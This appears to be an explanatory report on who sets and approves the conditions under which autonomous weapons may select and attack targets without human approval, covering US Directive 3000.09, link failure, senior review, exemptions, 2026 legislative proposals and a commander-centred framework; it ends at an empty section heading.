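# Human Oversight Thresholds for Autonomous Weapons: Who Decides When a Machine May Act Alone

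## Autonomous weapons and the links that connect them to people

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades. With most armed drones, however, a person steers the drone, or at least picks the target, over a radio, satellite or cable connection called the link. In war the enemy jams links, hills block them and distance weakens them, so a force that uses these drones has to decide beforehand what each one may do if it loses its link.

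A threshold is a condition that must hold before a weapon may take a given action without a person's approval. Under a simple threshold, a drone could attack an air-defence radar by itself only inside a marked area and until a set hour. Officers, officials and their critics disagree about who should set these conditions, how strict they should be, and what should happen when they no longer hold.

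### Three types of weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the *Defense Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress. Much of the debate borrows its terms from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons. It classifies weapons by what the operator decides rather than by technical sophistication, so a fairly crude weapon can be autonomous and a very advanced one semi-autonomous.

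A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which steers itself to that aircraft. The weapon's software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the final approach, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. With these, the crew relies on procedure to maximize the chance that only the operator's chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

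An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but its operator can stop an engagement (an attack on a particular target) before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Aegis combat system on US Navy warships can work this way against incoming missiles. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023), an annotated edition of the directive, cites Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence system as weapons with several modes that give the operator different amounts of control. Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive's first version in 2012.

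The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is the standard example of an autonomous weapon that needs no supervision. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds or receives a target and then strikes it. The Harpy looks for radar emissions and dives on their source. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 essay by Noah Tan, calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

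These types correspond roughly to three phrases common in the debate. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", an operator-supervised weapon has a human "on the loop", and a weapon that acts without either has its human "out of the loop". The phrases are useful but leave out two facts. The directive classes an operator-supervised weapon as one kind of autonomous weapon, and the person on the loop can veto its actions only while the link to it works. If the link fails, that person is out of the loop, and the weapon can keep selecting and attacking targets unless its designers have built in something to prevent that.

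Somebody chose to launch the Harpy over that area on that day, so "out of the loop" also wrongly suggests that no human judgment was involved. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service notes that American policy requires human judgment over the use of force but not manual control of the weapon. That judgment can be exercised through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

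### A tank formation and a model of tank

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group." The U.S. Department of Defense defines this as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of target or a particular model of tank or aircraft does not qualify.

If an officer sees tanks at a crossroads on a video feed and sends drones to destroy them, the officer has selected the targets. The weapon is semi-autonomous even if software works out which drone should hit which tank. If the order is instead to destroy any tank of that model in the valley, the software decides which objects to attack. The weapon is then autonomous, even if the drones, warheads and image-recognition program are the same. Under American policy, the second order may require a weapon that senior officials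 have specially approved, while the first does not. The 2012 directive used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it, which caused a lot of confusion. Scharre considers the new definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original order. If the drones then attacked in a way that violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the target would be responsible. An operator with a working link to the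 drones could look at the video and choose again, but if there is no link, someone has to decide before launch whether the drones may search.

### What a link carries and how it fails

A link carries commands to the weapon and brings back video and reports on the weapon's condition. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett, an Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says nearly all drones still need a human to fly the aircraft, navigate, work the camera and payload, and guide the last stretch to the target.

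First-person-view drones are small aircraft loaded with explosives, which a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the onboard camera. That video matters as much as the commands the pilot sends. Schwennesen reports in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with the control signal has not broken Ukraine's fleet of small drones, because Ukrainian developers found ways around it. Video remains an acute weakness for both sides.

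The video and control channels of a link can fail separately. A pilot who loses only the video can still send commands, but blindly. If the control channel fails while the video keeps running, the pilot can watch an attack but cannot stop it. Any rule that applies when "the link is lost" therefore has to specify which channel has failed.

Jamming is the best-known cause of link failure. A transmitter floods the frequencies in use with noise until the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. Spoofing, which feeds the receiver false signals, is harder to do, and Schwennesen found Russian forces much better at jamming than spoofing. Hills, buildings and, over long distances, the curve of the Earth can also block radio signals. Delay is a less obvious problem, since the link still works. But a truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in a second, so a pilot whose picture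 arrives a second late is aiming about 14 metres behind it.

A U.S. Department of Defense directive lists jamming, spoofing and degraded communications among the causes of weapon "failure", along with human error and faulty code. Designers must therefore plan for a lost link as they would for a software bug. The directive asks them to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It states that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking, so American policy does not imply that a weapon must hold its fire whenever the link drops.

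The question of who decides when a machine may act alone hardly arises for a drone that a person pilots remotely. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike with one such drone as work for three to six people. A pilot flies it, an operator watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. The crew controls the drone through a link, and if that link is cut, most of these drones crash or drift off course.

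### Cables and onboard autonomy

Some drones replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, a thin glass thread that unspools behind the drone as it flies and carries commands out and video back. According to Forces News' *Ukraine and Russia deploy next level fibre optic drones*, such a drone gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect or jam, can reach more than 20 kilometres past the enemy's front line, and stays up for around 20 minutes. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that these drones first appeared in large numbers in August 2024, during Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region of Russia.

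The cable's weight slightly reduces flight time and payload, and The National's *Russia to unleash fibre optic drone weapon to penetrate Ukraine lines* (2025) describes the drones as slower and less manoeuvrable. ThePrint lists terrain, battlefield debris and gunfire as further hazards. But the cable preserves the pilot's control right up to impact, which is a large advantage in policy terms. The American directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, and it gives wire-guided munitions as an example. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to its target seems to fall under that exception.

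The other answer is to have the weapon do more of the pilot's work itself, to varying degrees. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep chasing a target the operator had selected even after losing the data connection. That is still semi-autonomous. More autonomous drones can navigate without satellite positioning and recognise types of vehicle, functions that CSIS calls routine in Ukraine. The most autonomous weapon would take a goal, plan its own route, find a target and decide how to strike it. Bondar and Mande judge that nobody has fielded a weapon that does all of this, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Just Security cites reports that the V2U can already go from search to strike without an operator.

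A cable keeps the decision with a person during the flight but limits where the weapon can go. Onboard autonomy removes that limit, but people must then decide earlier, knowing less about what will be there when the weapon arrives.

### Capability, permission and responsibility

Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse three separate questions: what the machine can do, what its software currently allows it to do, and who is legally responsible for the result.

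The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril show how much the first two can differ. Just Security reports that the drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack as a group, under a single operator. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack, which puts a person in the loop. The Altius could pass for an autonomous weapon based on its capabilities, but it is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

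The Turkish Kargu-2 drone caused a dispute for much the same reason. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which STM rejects. The disagreement is about how someone set up and used the drone, so a list of its capabilities would not resolve it.

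A permission here means an action that the weapon's software will currently carry out without new human input. A rule in a manual, by contrast, restrains the crew, and it has no effect on a drone they can no longer reach unless engineers have also written it into the software. Anyone who says that "the operator always decides" should be able to show whether the software enforces this or only the procedure requires it.

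Legal responsibility rests on people. The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires those who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (orders that set out when and against whom a force may use weapons). If software permits an attack that the law forbids, such as one on soldiers who have just surrendered, that permission is not a legal defence.

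It is harder to say how much human judgment law and policy require. The directive calls for "appropriate levels", and a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within a weapon. This flexibility is useful because one standard has to cover both a warship with seconds to stop a missile and a drone circling a town, but it leaves officers without a test to apply. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations want to ban autonomous weapons instead, partly over concerns about unclear accountability.

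Bondar and Mande argue that the weapon is increasingly the software behind the drones, which combines sensor reports, assigns targets and will soon be able to order strikes without a person. A presidential memorandum ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, and they want the new version to adopt the CSIS definition, which covers any such software as well as the munition. The gap in the 2023 text may be narrower than they suggest, because that text defines an operator as a person. A target that only software has chosen is therefore not one that an operator has selected, and a drone sent to attack it would be hard to describe as semi-autonomous. But they are right that a reviewer who examines only the drone could miss where the target was chosen.

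### Where a threshold can sit

People can set a threshold at five steps of a mission, and who has the power to set it changes from step to step.

1. Official approval. Before units receive the weapon, officials can refuse it an autonomous mode, or allow one only against certain targets, such as incoming missiles.
2. The commander's limits. Before launch, the commander with release authority, meaning the power to order the weapon's use, fixes the area, the time and the permitted targets.
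3. Supervision. While the link works, the weapon may need an operator's approval for every engagement, or the operator may have only a chance to stop one.
4. Loss of the link. The weapon switches to a degraded mode, a reduced set of actions such as flying home, circling, or finishing an attack on a target that the operator had already selected. The US directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end it or obtain further input from the operator. With the link down, only the first is possible.
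5. Return of permission. When the link comes back, the weapon may resume under the old order or wait for a new one, and the force needs a rule for which.

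## Which officials must approve a weapon that can act alone

In the United States, three senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The Department of Defense sets the rules for this "senior review" in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive, due by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one, so this section describes the 2023 procedure, parts of which may have changed.

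### Two rounds of signatures

The first round of approval comes before "formal development". This stage starts at a standard checkpoint called Milestone B for the largest programmes, and for others after the preliminary design review, once engineers have dealt with the main technical risks. The approving officials are the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military. The second round comes before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. All three officials must approve in each round, so any one of them can block a weapon.

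Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. A unit can test an autonomous drone on a range without the second set of signatures, but it needs them before using the same prototype in war.

The service that wants the weapon submits the request. A working group supports the three officials who must sign it. Its members come from the policy, acquisition and research offices, the general counsel's office, the Pentagon's AI and testing offices, and the Joint Staff. Only government employees and serving military personnel may join, which keeps manufacturers out of the group. A service that is unsure whether its weapon needs a senior review can also ask the group for advice.

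These officials decide whether units may have the weapon and for what uses, but a commander with release authority decides whether to launch it in a particular attack.

### What the officials must verify

The first review is mostly about design and plans, and the second is mostly about results.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
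| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions |
| Correcting faults | No separate check | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
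| Monitoring | No separate check | Staff have a way to spot changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Other parts of the directive fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and the full legal review must consider the law of war, which protects civilians. But a design can change a good deal between the two rounds, so it is odd that the officials who review the finished weapon have no explicit duty to ask again about risks to non-targets.

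The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon with a large warhead should face harder tests than one that can damage only a small drone. It does not state how often a weapon may mistake a bus for a missile launcher, or how many trials the testers must run. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which suggests that the department expected numbers to come from outside the directive.

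### When an approved weapon changes

A new version of an approved weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For example, a weapon approved for attacking radars in the desert would probably need a new review before a unit could use it against trucks in a city.

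This is harder to apply to software because engineers may update a drone's recognition program many times a year, and the directive does not specify how much change is "substantial". It does require testers to check whether later changes have weakened critical safety features or created new "operating states", meaning conditions or modes that the weapon can be in. Changes to the rules for moving between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

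That last provision directly affects oversight thresholds. Suppose a drone can search, track and attack, and engineers add a rule letting it go from tracking to attacking without an operator's approval. The drone can now take that step alone, even though it has no new sensor or warhead. If it was previously semi-autonomous, the change also makes it an autonomous weapon, and it needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

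### Which weapons are exempt

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The directive calls these "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon may select only materiel, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles.
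- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones, robotic vehicles or uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Some kinds of electronic jamming would fit.

A weapon meant to select people as targets on its own therefore always needs the senior review or a waiver. The exemptions for supervised defence are easy to justify when a ship has seconds to react, the targets are missiles and an operator can halt the firing, but they also cover other situations. The exemption for defending uncrewed craft does not require the attack to be fast or large. The exemption for bases includes "networked" defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base. An operator may then be supervising it over a communications link, and could not stop it if the link broke.

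The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use a weapon. A drone could have the sensors and software to choose its own targets and still escape review if the department plans to use it only against targets an operator has selected. Just Security notes that the military fields some weapons this way. Acquisition guidance must require staff to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, preferably before development and again before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would have required senior approval. Under this policy, a commander who loses contact with a fleet of semi-autonomous drones cannot lawfully switch them to an autonomous mode that nobody has approved.

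The rest of the directive still applies to weapons exempt from the senior review. The services must test them realistically, obtain legal reviews and train the operators.

### The waiver for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the two rounds may request a waiver. Field commanders cannot request one directly, but they can report urgent needs through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

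The waiver covers the requirement for senior approval and the section listing what the signatories must verify. It does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and appropriate human judgment, and no Pentagon official can waive the law of war. An urgent weapon would therefore still have to be tested and legally reviewed, but senior officials would not have to check that work, and it may be less thorough as a result.

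The directive does not define "urgent", set an expiry date for waivers, or require the department to tell the public that it has granted one. A single official could therefore let a weapon into service for one emergency, and the waiver clause would not require a new decision when the emergency ended.

### The meaning of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both rounds of review start from the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary defines ordinary terms such as "operator" and "fielding" but not this phrase. In the Arms Control Association article *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) observes that the principle has never been clearly defined.

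Even people who work with the policy misread it. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point" to authorize an engagement. The policy has never contained that rule, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responded that he was "simply wrong".

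The confusion was still evident in June 2026, when a defence official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is hard to reconcile with a directive that defines weapons able to attack without further operator input and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to activate the weapon. If so, the statement is also true of the Harpy, and the public cannot learn from it who picks the target.

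The directive attaches specific requirements to the phrase. The controls must show operators which actions are theirs and which the weapon will perform. Operators need feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off, and the services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise the required judgment. But an operator could have all of this and still have only two seconds to consider each target, or have no further say over a weapon launched an hour earlier. The directive leaves the reviewers to decide whether either arrangement is good enough.

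Reviewers could in principle define the phrase case by case, as judges do with "reasonable care", but judges publish their rulings. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been, were or would be under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Secrecy about a weapon's abilities has an obvious military purpose, but it also leaves outsiders with no record of what "appropriate" has meant in practice or whether the officials have ever turned a weapon down.

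In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch credits the department with being serious about having policies and processes in place. But it calls the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems that these weapons raise, and says the 2023 version did not radically change the 2012 policy. In Human Rights Watch's view, a careful review does not settle whether the military should have such weapons at all.

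### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI in national security. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also ordered annual reviews of the directive so that policy would keep pace with the technology, CSIS reports.

The order followed months of argument over which limits the Pentagon should accept on military AI. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told the department to require suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Liang, the AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it in February and March. Liang attributes the Senate's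 new interest in military AI to growing unease over the administration's policy changes.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the timetable in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a similar concern that haste could cause unintended harm to a force's own side. Gallego also argued to NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war.

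Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 update, is less worried about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that his team had drafted that version to adapt to new technology. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, since no commander wants one that might hit friendly troops. That incentive is weaker when the likely victims of an error are civilians far from the unit that launched the weapon. It also depends on somebody finding the faults before the weapon reaches the field. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, Liang reports. The directive makes that office responsible for setting standards for realistic tests and judging whether the weapons it oversees have met them, so the cut could weaken the review even if the directive stays the same.

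### What Congress has proposed

Congress could put some of these rules into law through the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Senate and House started from quite different texts in June 2026.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would write the existing review process into statute, along with criteria for testing. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Liang lists the features that the weapons would need to have:

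- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that enables manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate clause would ban using autonomy or AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

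The Senate text urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and called for a command devoted to robotics and autonomous systems. Most of its language on autonomy came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft.

The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. It required the department to update its own policy while considering many of the same issues. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included sections on that update, a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Unlike the Senate approach, the House approach would let the department write the rule itself, so it could meet its obligation and still adopt a looser rule than the one it has.

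NOTUS points out that the Senate bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like either. The list of features partly answers this, because an engineer can check whether a weapon keeps records or has a means of ending an engagement. But it does not establish how long an operator must have to decide, or how many weapons one person may supervise. Liang's summary also leaves unclear what should happen to a weapon that flies out of range of its link. Under a strict reading, a requirement for supervision and manual control would rule out attacks by a weapon that nobody can contact. A looser reading would require only that the controls exist and work when the link does. Whether loitering munitions could attack under heavy jamming would depend largely on which reading the Pentagon's lawyers chose.

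On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which drew on the committee's own bill and the version the House passed on 22 July. Negotiators can keep, cut or rewrite either side's proposals, so the June provisions show each side's position but not what the law will require. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones. Such weapons could fall under the directive's exemptions for supervised defence and so need no senior review.

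### A minimum in law or room to adapt

*Hands on the Trigger*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law should set a minimum level of human involvement. The present rules lend that position some support because they rest on a directive, which is the department's own policy. The secretary can replace it in 90 days, the deputy secretary can waive its central procedure, and the officials who apply it rarely discuss the results. A statute would bind all of them until Congress changed it.

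Horowitz also supports a law, though he is relaxed about the rewrite. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by establishing in law "the centrality of the human" in decisions about the use of force. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who is behind some of the Senate provisions, argues that lethal decisions require "a conscience, not just an algorithm".

The arguments for flexibility are that the technology changes quickly and that rivals may use it. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, expects any policy on this technology to be out of date within six months, and thinks it has to account for what adversaries will bring to the battlefield. The Congressional Research Service reports that some military leaders similarly say the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS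 said that the military complies with all US laws, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully.

The arguments from speed and rivalry are stronger against some minimum requirements for human control than against others. A law requiring a person to approve every engagement would disable a warship's automatic missile defence when the crew most needed it, so it would need exceptions much like those in the directive. A law could instead require a named commander to set the area, duration and permitted targets before launch. That would allow missile defence and weapons that lose contact with their operators, and new technology would not make the law obsolete in six months. It would also allow many uses that supporters of a firm minimum might want to forbid.

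The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop is hard to reconcile with the case for flexibility. If the Pentagon means that a person approves each target, a law requiring that approval should constrain it little. Otherwise, flexibility would allow weapons that the department's public statement seems to rule out.

### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

The rules in the directive and the bills all need a definition of what they cover. The 2023 directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. A program that analyzes sensor feeds and recommends targets could therefore go without the senior review if officials treat it as an office tool.

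CSIS would treat autonomous targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, in training as well as in regulation. Under the 2023 procedure, the software would then need the same signatures, tests and legal reviews as an autonomous drone. A substantial change to its algorithms could require another review.

NOTUS reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation in Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many staff presumably worked in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a target. The use of AI came under scrutiny after US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, had labelled a military facility. NOTUS does not report that AI caused the error, but outdated data can mislead both people and programs, and testing the munition would not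 have exposed the problem.

Tan's position in Just Security is more modest. He thinks the directive needs tighter definitions but not an overhaul. People routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and the term "agentic warfare" has begun to add to the confusion. He thinks this can lead to dangerous oversights when a force deploys the weapons. Clearer terms would let the existing rules work as intended.

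The two views differ on a borderline case in which software proposes 50 targets, an officer approves the whole list in a minute, and drones attack them. Formally, the officer selected all 50, so the drones are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Tan's approach could address this by defining what counts as selecting a target, for instance by requiring the operator to have seen the evidence for each one. Under the CSIS approach, reviewers would examine the software itself and whether its users have the time and information to disagree with its proposals.

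The CSIS proposal addresses the problem more directly, but officials would have to decide which headquarters software needs review. That software ranges from maps and weather forecasts to programs that match weapons with targets. If the requirement were too broad, three of the busiest people in the Pentagon would be reviewing updates to planning tools. A workable rule might be to require review only when the software's output can become an order to strike without a person examining the individual target.

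### British and Australian wording, and the talks in Geneva

American allies use different wording that is about as flexible. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand on the weapon's operation. The British wording would therefore allow a weapon that loses its communications link to keep operating within those limits.

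Australia described its approach in a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, *Australia's System of Control and applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It treats control as a set of layers that a state builds up through design, legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement and the planning of each operation. No single layer has to include a person approving the final attack. If one layer fails, the others can still catch the problem, but every official can also assume that the important check happens in another layer.

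The British wording requires people to be involved in the attack itself, the American wording calls for judgment over "the use of force", and the Australian paper describes control across the weapon's whole life. None of the three sets a minimum that an outsider could measure.

Governments may eventually agree on international rules for autonomous weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they decided to start developing them. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draw up a text. The conference did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

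## The limits a commander sets before launch

Once officials have approved an autonomous weapon, a commander sets its operating area, time limit and targets before each launch. If the weapon then loses its communications link, nobody can correct those choices. Supporters of such weapons therefore have to show that a commander can judge an attack well enough in advance.

Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* that this is possible. Deveraux, an Army major and strategist at the US Army War College, published the monograph in January, five months before the order to rewrite the Pentagon's directive. He proposes rules for using autonomous weapons rather than for approving them.

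### The case for judging in advance

People design a weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it, and the weapon can act alone only within the limits they set. Deveraux therefore thinks a human is always in the loop. He thinks the terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop are misleading because they cover only the last moments of an attack. He also notes that the 2023 directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, and that one of its few instructions to users, to employ the weapons "with appropriate care" and within the law, could apply to any weapon.

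Deveraux borrows a clearer test from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Under Work's test, people have exercised enough judgment if they use the weapon as one step in a lawful attack that a person has deliberately decided to make. Deveraux would have policy state that the requirement for human judgment is met when a staff trained and certified on the weapon has planned a lawful attack.

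Legal scholars have described targeting in similar terms. Ekelhof (2018) argued in the *Naval War College Review* that the debate should focus on autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons, since staffs consider target selection during several phases of planning. Sari (2026) describes people selecting targets by narrowing a pool of possible ones step by step, using operational and legal criteria. He concludes that even a truly autonomous weapon does not fully automate either identifying or selecting targets.

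Artillery is the natural comparison because a gunner cannot recall a shell and must make every judgment about it before firing. Deveraux cites a 2018 US paper for the Geneva talks that describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a military objective, so using the weapon there would be much like shelling it. The comparison is weaker for a valley with farms and a road. A shell lands within minutes at a place somebody chose, but a drone may circle for an hour and then pick a truck that was 50 kilometres away at launch.

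The law of war also requires attackers to verify their targets. *Target Selection by Machines*, a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, asks when in the targeting process this has to happen, and whether the operator or the weapon must do it. Before launch, planners can establish that a certain kind of radar is a lawful target, but not that an object the weapon finds three hours later is one of those radars. A second Lieber Institute post, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says that handing selection or verification to a machine adds uncertainty, even though the operator still sets limits on the use of force. It treats that uncertainty as a legal challenge in its own right.

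Deveraux also wants to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control. That would make the phrase useless for telling a careful launch from a careless one, so his proposal depends on the specific duties he would give commanders, which he groups under four "pillars".

### Certification, authority, restrictions and accountability

Certification means that the people who plan for or operate these weapons have trained on them and passed a test. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to name one organisation to be responsible for the doctrine and training. For the Army, he suggests its artillery centre or its aviation centre. Qualified operators would receive a formal skill code, as soldiers do for other specialties. The course could follow the one for joint fires observers, the soldiers who help direct artillery and air strikes, which combines classroom work with graded, simulated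 missions. AI technicians could also advise the commander, but they would have a separate qualification.

The authority pillar covers who may order a launch. Deveraux warns against reserving that power for the secretary of defense or a combatant commander. Such a rule would be easy to write, but it would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that units would rarely get to use. He would vary the level by theatre and type of weapon, as the Army already does for its long-range tactical missiles and remotely scattered mines. A joint task force or division could control the most controversial weapons, those operating deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.

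One practical argument for Deveraux's warning, which he does not spell out, is that a battalion under heavy jamming may most need an autonomous weapon when it cannot reach a distant headquarters to ask for one. But a battalion has fewer lawyers and intelligence analysts than a division, and a mistaken attack can do political damage far beyond the battalion's sector. A division could deal with both problems by setting the permitted targets and areas, then letting the battalion decide when to use the weapon. Deveraux's framework allows this, since he says that a policy granting release authority can also restrict it.

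He suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that a weapon might confuse with civilian ones. It could also forbid the weapons' use in dense cities or where a mistake would have strategic consequences. He also considers permitting only a short list of distinctive targets instead, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles. That would address the most pressing international concerns, but he thinks it would make the weapons much less useful. He prefers to forbid certain actions and leave the rest to commanders.

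Writing rules as prohibitions makes sense when they are addressed to commanders, who can notice a danger that the drafters forgot. It would be a poor way to program the weapon, because the software would treat anything not prohibited as a permitted target. The commander's order therefore has to turn the general prohibitions into a list of what this weapon may attack on this mission.

Accountability covers what happens after a mistake. Deveraux wants fixed procedures for reporting and investigating incidents, with technical experts on the investigating team, and a database of mishaps like the one the Pentagon keeps for aviation safety. Investigators would look at the whole mission, from intelligence processing to the final decision. He does not think a commander or operator must lose their job over an unintended engagement; it would depend on the circumstances.

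### The checklist and the attack guidance

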